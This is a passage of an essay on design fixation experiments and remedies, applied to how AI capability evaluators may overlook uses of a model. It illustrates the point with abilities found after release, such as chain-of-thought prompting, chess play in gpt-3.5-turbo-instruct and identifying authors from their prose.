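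Perttula and Liikkanen gave 16 mechanical engineering students in Helsinki 20 minutes to invent devices for watering house plants while the owner was away. Half the students saw four varied examples, such as a pump on a timer and an ice cube that melted into the pot. The researchers divided each design by function, such as storing the water or regulating its flow, and counted how many categories of solution each student used.

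| Average per student | Saw examples | Saw no examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| Categories of solution | 12.9 | 13.0 |
| Categories not in the examples, as scored | 6.0 | 13.0 |

Only the last difference was significant. The students who had seen the examples did not use the examples' categories more often than the other students did, so Perttula and Liikkanen concluded that sampling explained the gap, rather than unconscious copying.

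Perttula and Liikkanen seem to have deducted the examples' categories only from the students who had seen them. Students who saw no examples have the same score in the last two rows, although they also used solutions that were in the examples. The deduction fits the paper's argument, since an idea you were shown isn't your own contribution, but it also created much of the gap between the groups. If everyone had received the same deduction, both groups might have scored about 6, leaving little sign of any narrowing. With eight students in each group, the experiment could also have missed a real effect.

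Some of the copying was deliberate. In the group with examples, 64% of ideas built explicitly on an earlier idea, compared with 57% in the other group. Perttula and Liikkanen point out that a designer who has a workable water tank may sensibly reuse it while changing another part. The examples also prompted new ideas. In 13 cases, a student mentioned an example just before coming up with a solution that wasn't in it.

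Sampling can't explain everything in the earlier experiments. It could explain why people who see an example have fewer new ideas to add, but not why they include a forbidden straw more often than people who never saw one. It also doesn't easily explain the peanut experiment. According to Viswanathan and Linsey, every participant's count excluded ideas that reused parts of the press. If so, the people who had not seen the press had no unfair advantage, yet they still had more ideas.

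Perttula and Liikkanen offer several reasons why their students might not have fixated on the examples. The students saw four different examples instead of one, and the researchers told them not to replicate the examples. They also produced about nine ideas each, compared with three or four in earlier studies, so fixation may be strongest at the start and fade as people keep working.

Whether a list of known risks can harm an evaluation depends on which explanation is right. If the effect is only sampling, the list does no harm, because the team can test everything on it and add its own ideas. In the Helsinki experiment, the examples covered about a dozen categories of solution, and each student who saw them added about six more, for a total of 18, compared with 13 for a student who saw no examples. If examples block ideas, the team may never think of some risks that it would have found without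 the list. Both effects could be present, and the list would still be worth having if it supplied more risks than it kept the team from finding.

### Evidence from working designers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people working alone for an hour or less on a problem that somebody else chose. In a review, Crilly looked for evidence from real projects and found very little, partly because of commercial secrecy. Researchers who observe professionals often have to leave out project details, and the expert designers Crilly interviewed about fixation described their general experience rather than particular projects.

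A few cases do look like fixation. The engineer Michael French described a delay of almost ten years in finding a solution for the gas turbine, which he blamed partly on engineers following established steam-turbine practice. The industrial designer Kenneth Grange worked on a train whose locomotive and carriages would stay permanently coupled. The design still had buffers, which a locomotive needs for shunting separate carriages. Grange's questions led the engineers to realise that this train didn't need them. They had previously built locomotives and carriages separately, but never a complete train.

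The buffers resemble the straws in the coffee cup experiment, since the designers kept a feature of an earlier design that no longer served a purpose. But the story comes from a case study of Grange's work, which didn't compare the designers with engineers who had never seen a locomotive. The jet engine story is even weaker evidence. Crilly calls such accounts anecdotes because nobody has explained what data they rest on or whether the engineers involved would agree with them.

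Case studies also have a selection problem. Patent examiners speak of a "technical prejudice" when experts in a field have avoided an idea that turns out to work. Crilly points out that the inventor's success is what reveals the earlier fixation. If nobody had questioned the buffers, there would be no story about them. Case studies can therefore show that professionals sometimes become fixated, but not how often, and they leave out every case in which nobody found the better idea.

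### What evaluators use as examples

Evaluators usually start with earlier benchmarks, published lists of risks and reports of successful attacks. They sometimes also have sample prompts in their instructions or examples written by another AI model. These materials seem to be the nearest equivalents of Jansson and Smith's drawings. They may narrow evaluators' ideas too, but inferring this from experiments on designers is a fairly large extrapolation.

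An earlier benchmark is the most like a drawing, because it shows a complete solution. A team that wants a new test of hacking might build another simulated company network because AISI built one, and so leave out attacks that don't involve breaking into a network. A list of risks is more like the partial list of words in the memory experiments. Someone who has just read the nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues named in 2023 may find it harder to think of a tenth. A report of a single attack, if the attack is unusual enough, might lead people to explore in depth an area they would otherwise have ignored, as Sio and colleagues' single uncommon example did.

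Evaluators also have good reasons to copy earlier tests. Running the same test on each new model lets them compare results, and a regulator or an employer may require certain tests, so a team that repeats last year's tests may not be fixated. Evaluators also have weeks instead of 45 minutes, which would help if fixation fades with time, but they may see the same benchmarks and lists for years.

Researchers could test the inference directly by giving two groups of evaluators the same model, showing only one group a standard list of risks, and asking both what else the model might be used for. To avoid the problem in the Helsinki study, they would have to count only the uses not on the list, for both groups.

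## Tested methods for breaking fixation

If fixation makes testers miss uses, the remedy could be easy to apply. Since at least 1933, psychologists have tried to break fixation by having people rename objects, take breaks, practise sorting things into odd categories or look at unusual examples. Some of these methods seem to work, but nobody appears to have tried them on people who test AI models for dangerous capabilities. In nearly every trial, the experimenter again supplied the goal.

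### Renaming the parts

The psychologist Tony McCaffrey uses a puzzle in which you have to fasten two heavy steel rings together. You have a long candle, a match and a two-inch cube of steel. Melted wax is too weak to hold the rings. The solution is to tie them together with the wick, which people tend to overlook because they think of a wick as something to light.

McCaffrey's generic-parts technique is a procedure for noticing things like the wick. Bownds (2012) quotes the instructions in *Innovation relies on the obscure*, a blog post named after McCaffrey's paper. You draw a diagram of each object and its parts. For each entry, you ask whether it can be broken into smaller parts, and if so, you add them on the level below. You also ask whether your description implies a use, and if it does, you replace it with a description of the material and shape.

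"Candle" splits into "wax" and "wick". "Wick" implies lighting it, so you write "string" instead. "String" implies tying things, so you could go on to "strands of cotton", but by then you have probably seen the answer. People who notice the string easily find a way to get it out, such as scraping off the wax on the edge of the cube.

McCaffrey's *Innovation Relies on the Obscure* (2012) reports that people trained in the technique solved 67% more problems than a control group. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Stumped by a Problem?*, the trained group solved more than 80% of the eight problems. That implies about 49% for the control group. In one of the problems, described in Scientific American's *Rethinking Labels Boosts Creativity*, people had to complete an electric circuit with wires that were too short. Those who renamed the shaft of a screwdriver as a length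 of metal realised that it could bridge the gap.

Older experiments also suggest that what an object is called affects whether people find new uses for it. *Does Labelling Preinventive Forms Cause Functional Fixedness?* (Preis, 2020) describes how Sam Glucksberg and Joseph Danks gave people a similar screwdriver problem in 1968. More people solved it when the experimenters labelled the blade and the handle separately. Making the two parts differ in colour or gloss didn't help, so the labels must have done more than point out that there were two parts. People were also more likely to find a new use for a wrench when the experimenters called it a "peem".

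In Preis's own experiment, eighty students invented an object and then thought of six uses for it. They took about 21 seconds per use whether or not they had to name the object after each one. Perhaps a name gets in the way only when people have long associated it with a use, and these objects were new.

Nobody seems to have repeated McCaffrey's trial, and there is reason to expect a smaller effect if someone did. He developed the technique partly by studying the puzzles that psychologists use in experiments, so it may suit those puzzles better than other problems. He also found that all 1,001 historical inventions he examined relied on some obscure feature or function, which is not very surprising, because somebody would probably have made the invention earlier if the crucial feature had been obvious.

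The only follow-up trial seems to be *Effectiveness of generic-parts technique in idea generation* (Akao, Yamakawa and Kiyokawa, 2018), and it had the opposite result. Of its 94 undergraduates, one group learned the technique from a worked example of a bell and practised it on two more objects. The other group read 180 words and wrote down the first word that each brought to mind. Everyone then listed unusual uses for an umbrella, and the trained group came up with fewer.

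Free association may be good practice for listing ideas, which would have given the control group an advantage. A count of ideas also doesn't measure how varied or unusual they were. But the two trials' results can both be true. McCaffrey's participants knew that they had to join two rings, so when they wrote "string" they could match it to that goal. Someone listing uses for an umbrella has no such goal to match with "thin metal rods". The technique may help people find a means to a goal they already have, without helping them think of goals.

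### Practising a different view

A shoe is footwear, but if you have a nail and no hammer, it is also something to hit nails with. "Things to hit nails with" is a goal-derived category, which is psychologists' term for a category people make up to serve a purpose. *Goal-Derived Categorization as Predictor of Problem-Solving Performance* (Chrysikou, 2005) tested whether practice in making such categories helps people solve puzzles.

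Chrysikou divided 140 undergraduates into four groups of 35. Two groups practised putting items into alternative categories, and one of these practised with some objects from the later puzzles. The other two groups looked for hidden figures or did word association. All four then tried seven puzzles, including the candle problem and the two-string problem. The groups that practised categorizing did notably better, and the type of training predicted success better than students' sex or SAT scores did. *When shoes become hammers* (Chrysikou, 2006) added an experiment with 80 people, in which the practice helped even though nobody had told them it was relevant.

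Every category of this kind includes a purpose, so someone who writes "things to hit nails with" next to a shoe has thought of a goal as well as a use. The exercise therefore looks promising for evaluators, although Chrysikou measured only whether people could reach goals stated in the puzzles.

Listing many uses has a weaker record. *An Experimental Comparison of Approaches to Training Insight* (MacGregor, Cunningham and Walinga, 2020) reviewed 30 experiments that trained people to solve puzzles of this type. Training in restructuring, which means questioning assumptions and describing the problem differently, produced a significant benefit in 19 of 21 experiments. Training in generating alternatives, which included listing uses and making up categories, did so in only 4 of 7. All three failures came from a 1961 article by Carl Duncan, whose participants listed many uses or unusual uses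 for objects before trying the two-string problem. Overall, they did no better than people who hadn't listed any.

MacGregor and colleagues then compared the approaches in two experiments. In the first, restructuring produced more ideas than practice, but only when people heard the instructions rather than read them. In the second, it did so even with written instructions, and it also produced more varied ideas than training. It isn't clear why written instructions were enough only in the second experiment.

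A success rate of 19 in 21 is probably inflated. MacGregor and colleagues searched only peer-reviewed journals, where failures are less likely to appear. Sio and Lortie-Forgues (2024), in *The Impact of Creativity Training on Creative Performance*, combined 169 studies of creativity training in general and found signs of substantial publication bias. Correcting for it reduced the average benefit from 0.53 standard deviations to about 0.3. Half the studies had 53 participants or fewer, and fewer than one in ten was large enough to be likely to detect an effect of 0.3. If restructuring has an effect of about that size, most small experiments on it should have failed to reach significance.

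In *Creativity Enhancement Methods for Adults*, Haase, Hanel and Gronau also found an average effect of 0.53, across 332 results, but saw no evidence that failures were missing. The results varied so much that Haase and colleagues expect researchers to find reversed effects occasionally. Akao and colleagues' umbrella trial could be one. Both meta-analyses cover many kinds of creativity, so they are only a rough guide to how well training breaks fixation.

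### Taking a break

In a typical experiment on breaks, some people work on a problem, put it aside and come back to it, while others work straight through. Psychologists call any benefit of the break "incubation". Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) combined 52 studies in *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* and found an average benefit of 0.39 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who took a break did better than about 65% of those who didn't.

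An earlier meta-analysis of 117 studies found that breaks helped more with open-ended tasks, such as listing uses for an object, than with verbal or visual puzzles that have one answer. The benefit was also larger when people had worked longer before stopping. Evaluators' work is closer to the open-ended tasks, so breaks may help them.

Two common explanations for why breaks work are that people forget the idea that was blocking them, or that they come across something during the break that suggests a new one. Pedret and Shu (2019), in *Informing Design Defixation Using Interventions for Psychiatric Disorders*, review the evidence on designers and conclude that a break helps most early in a project, but only after the designer has got stuck. Badly timed interruptions lead to fewer ideas.

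An evaluator who has overlooked a use won't feel stuck, so it's hard to know when to take a break. Evaluations that last weeks also include nights and weekends off, so teams may already be getting most of the benefit. A break might do more for a team that tries to think of every risk in a one-afternoon workshop.

### Warnings and demonstrations

Telling people to avoid an idea is easy, and sometimes it works. Neroni and Crilly recount that Luchins's instruction "don't be blind" cut the effect of habit in his water-jar problems by about 55% in some groups. Telling people what to avoid also worked in Chrysikou and Weisberg's design experiment, but not in some others.

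The largest test suggests that telling people not to copy an example does very little. Vasconcelos, Neroni and Crilly, in *The effect of explicit instructions in idea generation studies*, asked 303 participants how people could avoid buying a series of ever-larger bicycles as they grow up. Most participants saw an example solution, such as a modular bike with swappable parts, and their instructions ranged from forbidding them to use its features to requiring them to. Encouragement increased copying, but people who were discouraged or forbidden from using the features used about as many of them as people who had no instructions.

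They also used about as many of the example's features as people who had never seen it. There may have been little copying for the instructions to prevent, so this result doesn't clearly show that they failed. But seeing the example did affect the number and kinds of ideas people had, and the instructions didn't change that. A team leader who tells evaluators not to write another network-intrusion test might get fewer of those tests but no wider range of others.

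Lectures on fixation have had mixed results too. Pedret and Shu describe a 2013 experiment in which engineering students heard a lecture on fixation just before a group design task and produced less flawed designs. But the design academics who tried to shell peanuts became fixated even though they knew about fixation. Pedret and Shu suggest that timing made the difference, because only the students had just been reminded to watch for fixation.

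Perhaps people accept that fixation is common but don't believe it affects them. Neroni and Crilly tested this by showing some people their own fixation. They recruited 168 students online and analysed the results of the 109 who completed the tasks properly. One group solved water-jar problems and then learned whether they had missed a simpler solution to the last one. Another group read about the same problems and answered questions on fixation, and a control group did only arithmetic.

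All participants then looked for words along a path through a grid of letters. After six grids with the same ten-letter solution, they got one that also had a six-letter solution. In the control group, 92% still used the ten-letter solution, as did 94% of those who had only read about fixation and 72% of those who had seen a demonstration of their own fixation.

The demonstration helped, but nearly three-quarters of the people given it still missed the shorter path. On a final grid where the long path no longer worked, 33% of this group found the answer, compared with 26% of those who had only read about fixation and 18% of the control group. Differences of that size could easily be chance in groups of fewer than 40. The training and test puzzles also used the same trick, a shortcut that people miss after using a longer route several times. Finding such a shortcut is very different from thinking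 of new uses for an AI model.

An AI company could give its evaluators a similar demonstration by showing them an ability that their own tests missed in an earlier model. This would probably convince them more than a lecture on the water-jar experiment, but it might also lead them to check very carefully for that one ability.

### Unusual examples and steering

For *How minimal executive feedback influences creative idea generation*, Ezzat, Camarda and colleagues (2017) had access to five years of answers to the question of how to drop an egg ten metres without breaking it. Of these answers, 81% involved cushioning the landing, slowing the fall or protecting the egg. The rest included training an eagle to carry the egg down, freezing the egg, and dropping it from 11 metres, presumably so that it would still be whole after the first ten.

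Earlier experiments with the same task found that people had more original ideas after seeing an unusual example, and fewer and less original ideas after seeing a common one. This is one reason to use analogies from distant fields, which should be less likely to remind people of what they already know. Pedret and Shu report that close examples help most early in a project and distant ones later, preferably once the designer is stuck. But some experiments have found close examples more useful than distant ones. The page of help in the peanut experiment mixed analogies with other hints, so we can't tell which reduced the copying.

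Someone also has to choose the analogy. An evaluator could ask what a forensic linguist would do with a ransom note, and then whether a language model could do the same. But if nobody on the team has heard of forensic linguists, nobody will think to ask this.

Ezzat and colleagues tried steering people away from common ideas instead of giving them new ones. Sixty psychology students each spent ten minutes typing ideas for the egg task into a chat with an experimenter. In one group, the experimenter replied to each common idea by telling the student to search for another path, and to each unusual idea by telling them to continue. A second group got the opposite replies, and a third got only an acknowledgement.

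| Replies | Common ideas per person | Unusual ideas per person |
|---|---|---|
| Steering away from common ideas | 5.15 | 6.75 |
| Acknowledgement only | 6.75 | 4.70 |
| Steering towards common ideas | 7.85 | 2.75 |

Steering people away from common ideas increased the number of unusual ideas by 44% compared with simply acknowledging each idea. That difference was barely significant in a one-sided test, but the difference between the two steered groups was much clearer. The total number of ideas hardly changed, so the feedback seems to have redirected people's effort rather than increased it.

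Matching the replies to the ideas matters. In a second experiment with 40 students, one group received the reply "search for another path" after everything they typed, and another always received "continue in this path". The two groups' results did not differ significantly. Constantly telling evaluators to think differently may therefore have no effect.

The experimenter could give this feedback without knowing any unusual answers, because it only required recognising the common ones. A lead evaluator with a list of last year's tests could do the same, encouraging any proposal that wasn't a version of something on the list. But the experiment counted ideas without measuring how many different kinds there were, so someone who thought of the eagle and heard "continue" might have gone on to suggest a hawk and an owl. If a team wants to cover more kinds of risk, the lead would have to direct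 people to a different kind of idea after a few similar proposals.

### Ranking the methods

The table ranks the methods by the strength of the evidence that they reduce fixation or help people find new ideas, not by the size of the benefit. The order is a judgement, especially in the lower half. If a method has several conflicting trials and the largest one failed, it ranks below a method with a single promising result.

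| Method | Reason for its position | Tested without a stated goal? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Breaks | Dozens of studies, with a moderate average benefit | Yes, and helped people list ideas |
| 2. Restructuring | 19 of 21 published experiments, probably with failures missing | No |
| 3. Alternative categories | Two positive experiments with 220 people in total | No, though the exercise itself produces purposes |
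| 4. Generic parts | One large benefit that nobody has repeated | Yes, and people listed fewer uses |
| 5. Unusual or distant examples | More novel ideas in many studies, but often fewer kinds | Rarely; most studies set a design task |
| 6. Steering feedback | One positive experiment with 60 people | No |
| 7. Demonstrating people's own fixation | One positive experiment, with most people still fixated | No |
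| 8. Instructions to avoid an idea | Conflicting results, and little effect in the largest trial | Rarely; most studies set a design task |

A team that has already written a threat model has goals to work from, so restructuring and the generic-parts technique could help it find overlooked ways to reach them. If the threat is extortionists, for example, the team could list the parts of an extortion attempt and redescribe those parts and the model being evaluated.

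There is much less evidence on how to think of goals in the first place. Breaks help people list uses for objects, but this only roughly indicates whether they would help people think of harms. Practice with alternative categories might help because each category names a purpose, and steering feedback might help if the lead evaluator applied it to a list of harms. Nobody seems to have tested either method for this purpose. Researchers have built tools to help people think of more varied tests for AI models, but the experiments described here mostly used students, puzzles and household objects.

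### Redescribing a chatbot

The word "chatbot" implies a use, much as "wick" does. *Trapped by Expectations* (2025) offers some precedent for this comparison by applying functional fixedness to people who search for information by chatting with a language model. The following example illustrates how an evaluator might use McCaffrey's technique, but doesn't test it.

The evaluator asks whether "chatbot" implies a use, and it does, because "chat" is in the name. A description that leaves out chatting is "a system that estimates what text comes next from everything written so far". Each part of that description suggests tests that have little to do with conversation.

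| Part of the description | What it brings to mind | Possible tests |
|---|---|---|
| "everything written so far" | A writer's habits are clues to the next word, so a good guesser should notice them | Infer who wrote a passage, or the writer's age or first language; tell whether two anonymous accounts belong to one person |
| "what text comes next" | The missing text could be something that somebody has hidden or hasn't written yet | Guess the blacked-out parts of a document; predict how a particular person would answer a message |
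| "text" | People write many things down in symbols besides sentences | Look for patterns in server logs, DNA sequences or lists of payments |
| "estimates" | The system gives some continuations a higher probability than others | Use the probabilities to find altered words in a contract, or to check whether a private document was in the training data |

An evaluator who thinks of the model as a chatbot would probably start by checking whether it answers harmful questions. Testing whether it can infer who wrote a passage is different, because the passage could be a harmless restaurant review and the harm would come from what someone did with the author's name.

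This example benefits from hindsight. Researchers have already shown that language models can identify authors, and it's easy to pick a description that leads to an answer you know. A fair trial would need evaluators who had never heard of the ability, and a comparison group that kept the word "chatbot".

The new description still implies a use, because "estimates what text comes next" sounds like the autocomplete on a phone. Under McCaffrey's procedure, the evaluator would go further, perhaps to "a very large set of numbers that turns a sequence of symbols into probabilities for the next symbol". That is more neutral, but it probably suggests fewer tests. In the two-rings problem, you can stop at "string" because you know you need to tie something, but an evaluator without a goal can't tell which level of description is useful.

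A redescription can also leave things out. This one best fits a base model, a language model trained to continue text but not yet to act as an assistant. It omits images and the tools that let a model run commands on a computer. A team that relied on it too heavily could write a dozen tests of authorship and forget to check whether the model can break into a network. It would be safer to write several descriptions, including one of the complete product with all its tools.

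Even when the team has a good description of something the model might be able to do, someone still has to see why it would matter. "Infer who wrote a passage" could sound like a parlour game until a colleague points out that a government might want to use it to identify an anonymous critic.

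## Model abilities found after release

After release, people have found AI models doing several things their developers had not announced, such as naming the author of a passage. We can ask which of the five ways of missing an ability best explains each discovery.

These histories are more relevant than the experiments with candles and bicycle racks because they are about AI models. But people mostly recorded them because the ability was surprising, so they are not a representative sample.

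### Step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 and gave the first outside users access in June. The company had tested the model's arithmetic and found that it got most multiplication problems wrong.

Some early users reached GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that offered the model under the name Dragon. In July 2020, according to Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue*, players and other early users found that GPT-3 could solve problems it normally got wrong if they wrote a scene in which a character worked through the problem step by step.

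This helps because a model like GPT-3 has nowhere to keep an intermediate result except in the text it is writing. Gwern treats the calculation as a chain in which one wrong step ruins the answer. If the model gets each step right with probability p, then for a problem with n steps:

P(right answer) = pⁿ

Making each step a little more reliable makes a correct answer much more likely. In a five-step problem, raising the chance of getting each step right from 90% to 99% raises the chance of getting all five right from 59% to 95%. Gwern guesses that GPT-3 didn't write out steps unprompted because people rarely do so in the kind of text it learned to imitate.

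In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which described giving models a few worked examples before each question. That May, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that the examples weren't necessary. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised a model's score on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%.

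Kojima's team got that jump with text-davinci-002, a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, so the jump doesn't measure what OpenAI's testers missed in 2020. The same sentence also helped the original GPT-3, but much less.

Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, counts 19 months between the GPT-3 paper and the chain-of-thought paper by Wei and colleagues. He takes the case as a sign that nobody may be able to evaluate a model's capabilities reliably before release. He may be right, but the 19 months overstates how long the technique took to discover. Users had found it within about two months, and Gwern recalls that GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed it widely, so anyone who read the right forums could have learned of it for most of that period. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, later rediscovered it, as did several academic teams, who called it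 "scratchpad" or "chain of thought".

This is a case of under-elicitation, one of the five ways to miss an ability. Arithmetic was on OpenAI's list of tests, so the testers had thought of the use, but they didn't know how to ask the model for it. It resembles the candle problem, where people know the goal but overlook a means within reach.

There were far more players than testers at OpenAI, and the players were trying all sorts of things, which might be enough to explain why one of them found the trick. It could also be that the testers were fixated on question and answer, while players of a game full of characters naturally wrote dialogue.

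### Chess in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct

OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on 18 September 2023. Unlike ChatGPT, which is used through conversation, this model continued a given piece of text. Slatton (2023) posted the same day (UTC) that it could play chess at about 1800 Elo.

Elo ratings predict results. A player's expected score against an opponent, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

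With a rating of 1800, the model would be expected to score 99% against a player rated 1000, about the level Slatton had once hoped GPT-4 would reach. He had tried giving GPT-4 long instructions, describing the board and asking it to reason in steps. It still lost badly to a chess program set to look only one move ahead, and he announced that GPT-4 could not play chess.

Step-by-step reasoning, which had improved GPT-3's arithmetic, was among the things that hadn't helped with GPT-4's chess. Someone replied that Slatton should leave all of that out and stay close to a plain list of moves. Slatton gave the new model a prompt that looked like the record of a game between grandmasters, cut off where the next move should come. The model beat the chess program Stockfish at a level he estimated at 1700 and lost respectably at 2000.

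Slatton had changed both the model and the prompt, so it was unclear from his games which change mattered more. But other people soon confirmed that the model could play. One user ran 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and found that 99.7% of the model's roughly 8,000 moves were legal. *Debunking the Chessboard*, an analysis of hundreds of games, put the model's rating at around 1750. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1800 would score about 57% of the points against one rated 1750, so the gap is small.

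The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini built a bot that let anyone play chess against the new model. In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) told readers that they "should be very surprised". The new model beat him, while GPT-4 couldn't finish a game against him without making illegal moves.

Carlini also found that the model's strength depended on what came earlier in the text. He gave it puzzles from real games, then the same positions reached through legal but absurd moves, and it did only half as well on the second set. When he began a game with a joke opening that brings out the king on the second move, it replied in kind with one of the worst moves possible. The model was predicting how a written game would continue, and in a record full of bad moves the next move is probably bad too. A tester who looked for weaknesses using strange positions would therefore have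 underrated it.

*The Chess Transformer* (2020) had already trained language models to play chess, using the text of more than two million games. According to messages that Slatton's thread quotes or mentions, Boris Power of OpenAI had said that GPT-4 played at a rating of about 1800, and someone had added a chess test to OpenAI's public collection of evaluations six months earlier.

In December 2023, OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* disclosed in an appendix that GPT-4's training data included chess games, all by players rated 1800 or higher. Someone at OpenAI presumably chose that threshold with chess in mind. The disclosure doesn't cover gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but it's a reasonable guess that this model learned from similar data.

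Chat models had looked bad at chess, but a year later the blogger Dynomight got GPT-4o, a chat model, to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Willison (2024) recounts in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* that two changes made most of the difference: giving the model three examples of a position and a legal answer, and having it repeat all the previous moves before adding its own. GPT-4o evidently had much of the ability already, and the chat format had obscured it.

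The chat format can't explain everything, though. Willison noted that no other company's models had yet shown any talent for chess, and *Rauno's Shortform* reports that Dynomight found no gap nearly as large between other companies' base and chat models. The training games probably created the ability, and the chat format then made it hard to see.

Chess is therefore another case of under-elicitation, caused partly by training, and the people who missed the ability were outsiders. Slatton's first attempt looks a bit like functional fixedness, since he explained the task and described the board as you would to a person in conversation. But it took only one reply to correct his mistake, and he probably got that reply because he had published his failure.

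### Naming an author from the prose

Scholars were identifying authors by their style long before language models existed. OpenAI warned in its March 2023 safety report on GPT-4 that the model could help to identify people when combined with outside data. Recognising someone from their prose alone could lead to the same harm without that data.

The early evidence is anecdotal. *Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 research post, describes how the pseudonymous researcher janus showed that GPT-4's base model could identify the essayist Gwern as the author of a 300-word comment, with 92% confidence. A commenter on the post recalls janus demonstrating a looser version with GPT-3, which guessed which famous authors an unknown writer most resembled.

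The post's own experiment tested whether GPT-3.5 could infer a writer's traits, rather than their name, from about 300 words of their dating profile.

| Trait | GPT-3.5 correct | Correct if you follow population shares |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 86% | 50% |
| Ethnicity | 82% | 60% |
| Education | 79% | 56% |
| Sexual orientation | 67% | 93% |

The model guessed gender well enough to surprise many people, including machine-learning researchers, though it did worse than the baseline on sexual orientation. The post argues that they shouldn't have been surprised, because knowing who is writing makes it easier to predict what they will write next. An evaluator who thought of a chatbot as a text predictor might reason the same way.

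The journalist Kelsey Piper privately tested new models by pasting in about a thousand words she had never published and asking who wrote them. SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words of unpublished work* (2026) quotes her post of 17 April 2026, in which she says models usually gave flattering wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had just released, correctly identified her.

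In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper reports that a model identified her as the author of a draft column from 125 words of it. It also identified her from a school progress report, a film review, a fantasy novel and a college application essay she had written 15 years before. The application essay needed a longer prompt because the model tended to avoid identifying an applicant. She repeated tests without any link to her account, and a friend got the same result on another computer. A week earlier, Opus 4.6 had firmly attributed the film review to a different writer.

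Other writers tested whether the model could identify them from their writing. Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, says it did so reliably, even though he calls himself one of the most minor internet personalities. According to FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026), the columnist Megan McArdle found that the model needed 1,132 words of her unpublished novel to identify her, and fewer words of a eulogy. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that the model also identified Tom Chivers, but he used a passage from his 2019 book, which the model may have seen in training.

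Mills gives a good reason for doubt in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*. Piper is well known in a particular niche and writes in its typical style, so a model might offer her name for anything that sounds like that niche. Piper's own checks partly support him. When she pasted in messages by a friend with little public writing, Claude wrongly guessed two other people from the same circle, one of whom was Piper. A reader of her article suggested that the model had learned that Piper runs this test and was trying her name first.

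A much larger test answers most of these doubts. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the author of a single text without web access, a list of candidates or writing samples. The texts included 15,000 anonymous reviews written for a 2020 machine-learning conference, which had never been public. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of them, which it could not have done by repeatedly guessing one famous name. The model also named the account behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users, and when it rated its confidence at 25% or higher, it was right 87% of the time.

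Mills was right that fame matters. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 rate its familiarity with various authors, then gave it their stories. It identified 92% of the stories by authors it rated as well known, 20% of those by authors it rated as moderately familiar, and none of the 91 by unknown authors.

Testers could easily have underestimated the ability if they had given the model too little computing time. For Reddit users whom Fable 5.2 rated as slightly familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest, but it barely changed for the most familiar users.

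Part of the ability probably went unnoticed for years, and part of it arrived late. GPT-4's base model could already name Gwern, who is extremely prolific, but models kept failing Piper's test until April 2026. Desai and colleagues tested a related skill by running one prompt on 72 models from the past two years. The models had to tell whether a person or an AI supplied a text's ideas, and which of them wrote its prose. GPT-4o, from 2024, got both right for 27% of texts, close to the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.2, from 2025, got both right for 59%, and the best current models do so for 91%. Researchers who dismissed prompted models as detectors of AI text in 2024 were largely correct at the time.

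Other work gives models a search engine. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, removed the names and links from 338 Hacker News profiles and had an AI agent try to identify the owners, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. It correctly identified 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. But the agent relied mainly on clues such as employers and interests, and the profiles belonged to people who hadn't tried to hide. A team that ran this kind of test might reasonably think it had covered deanonymization, and never check whether the model could identify people from writing style alone.

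Of the three cases, author identification comes closest to a use nobody had thought of that has clear potential for harm. It isn't a clean example, because we don't know whether anyone at OpenAI thought of the test in 2023 and decided it wasn't worth running. By 2026, at least one journalist was running it on every major release, and she noticed the change quickly.

### Proteins, photographs and mazes

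DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold2 in July 2021. The system predicts the shape a protein folds into, and DeepMind had trained and tested it mainly on single protein chains. Biologists also want to know how two proteins fit together. Within days, Yoshitaka Moriwaki, a researcher in Japan, reported that AlphaFold2 could often predict this if users joined the two sequences with a long flexible linker and submitted them as a single protein.

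Everyone in the field already had the goal, so Moriwaki contributed a means of reaching it, much like tacking the box to the wall. But it would be wrong to conclude that DeepMind had overlooked complexes.

 It published AlphaFold-Multimer, a version trained specially for complexes, that October, and work of that kind had probably begun before anyone posted about linkers.

Photo geolocation became well known in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, a model that can reason at length about an image. Players of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing where a photograph was taken, began testing it. Sam Patterson, a master-level player, reported that month that o3 had beaten him, even after he put false location data in the image files.

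OpenAI had already included geolocation in its 2023 tests of the first version of GPT-4 that could read images. Gwern's *'truesight (stylometry)' directory* (2023), a running bibliography, lists a 2025 paper by Jay and colleagues on how precisely such models can locate a photograph. The main change was that the models got better at it, so the best explanation is that the ability wasn't fully developed when the early testers looked.

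In May 2025, Google released Veo 3, which generates short videos from a description or a starting image. That September, the company's own researchers reported abilities that nobody had specifically trained it for. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Veo 3 a picture and an instruction, such as to trace the edges of the objects or move a marker through a maze, and checked whether the resulting video contained the solution. Veo 3 managed many of these tasks to some extent, and generally did better than its predecessor, Veo 2.

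Solving a maze is far from a video generator's usual purpose, and quite possibly nobody considered it when Google was preparing the release. But the comparison with Veo 2 suggests that earlier testers would have had less to find. The paper also doesn't state when its authors first had the idea, which might have been before May.

### Surprises that did not hold up

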